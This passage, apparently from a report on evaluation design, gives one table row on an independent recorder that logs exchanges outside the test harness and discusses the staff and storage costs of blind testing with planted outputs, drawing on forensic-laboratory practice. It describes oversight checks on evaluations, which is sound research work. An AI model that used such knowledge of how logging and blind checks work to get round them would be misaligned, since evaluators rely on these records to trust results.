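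| 12. A second recorder outside the harness logs the same exchanges | 2, 4, 5 | Disputed claims | 1.1 to 2.8 times the log's size, from Dai and colleagues |

Storage costs little for a run of this size. Staff time probably costs more, but there is less evidence about it. Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time staff for a blind testing programme at a laboratory that aimed to submit about 70 cases a month. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston managed without a substantial budget increase, but warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find the programme hard to copy. A small evaluation team has the same difficulty, because whoever plants the outputs can't also judge them. Two teams could solve this by preparing planted outputs for each other.
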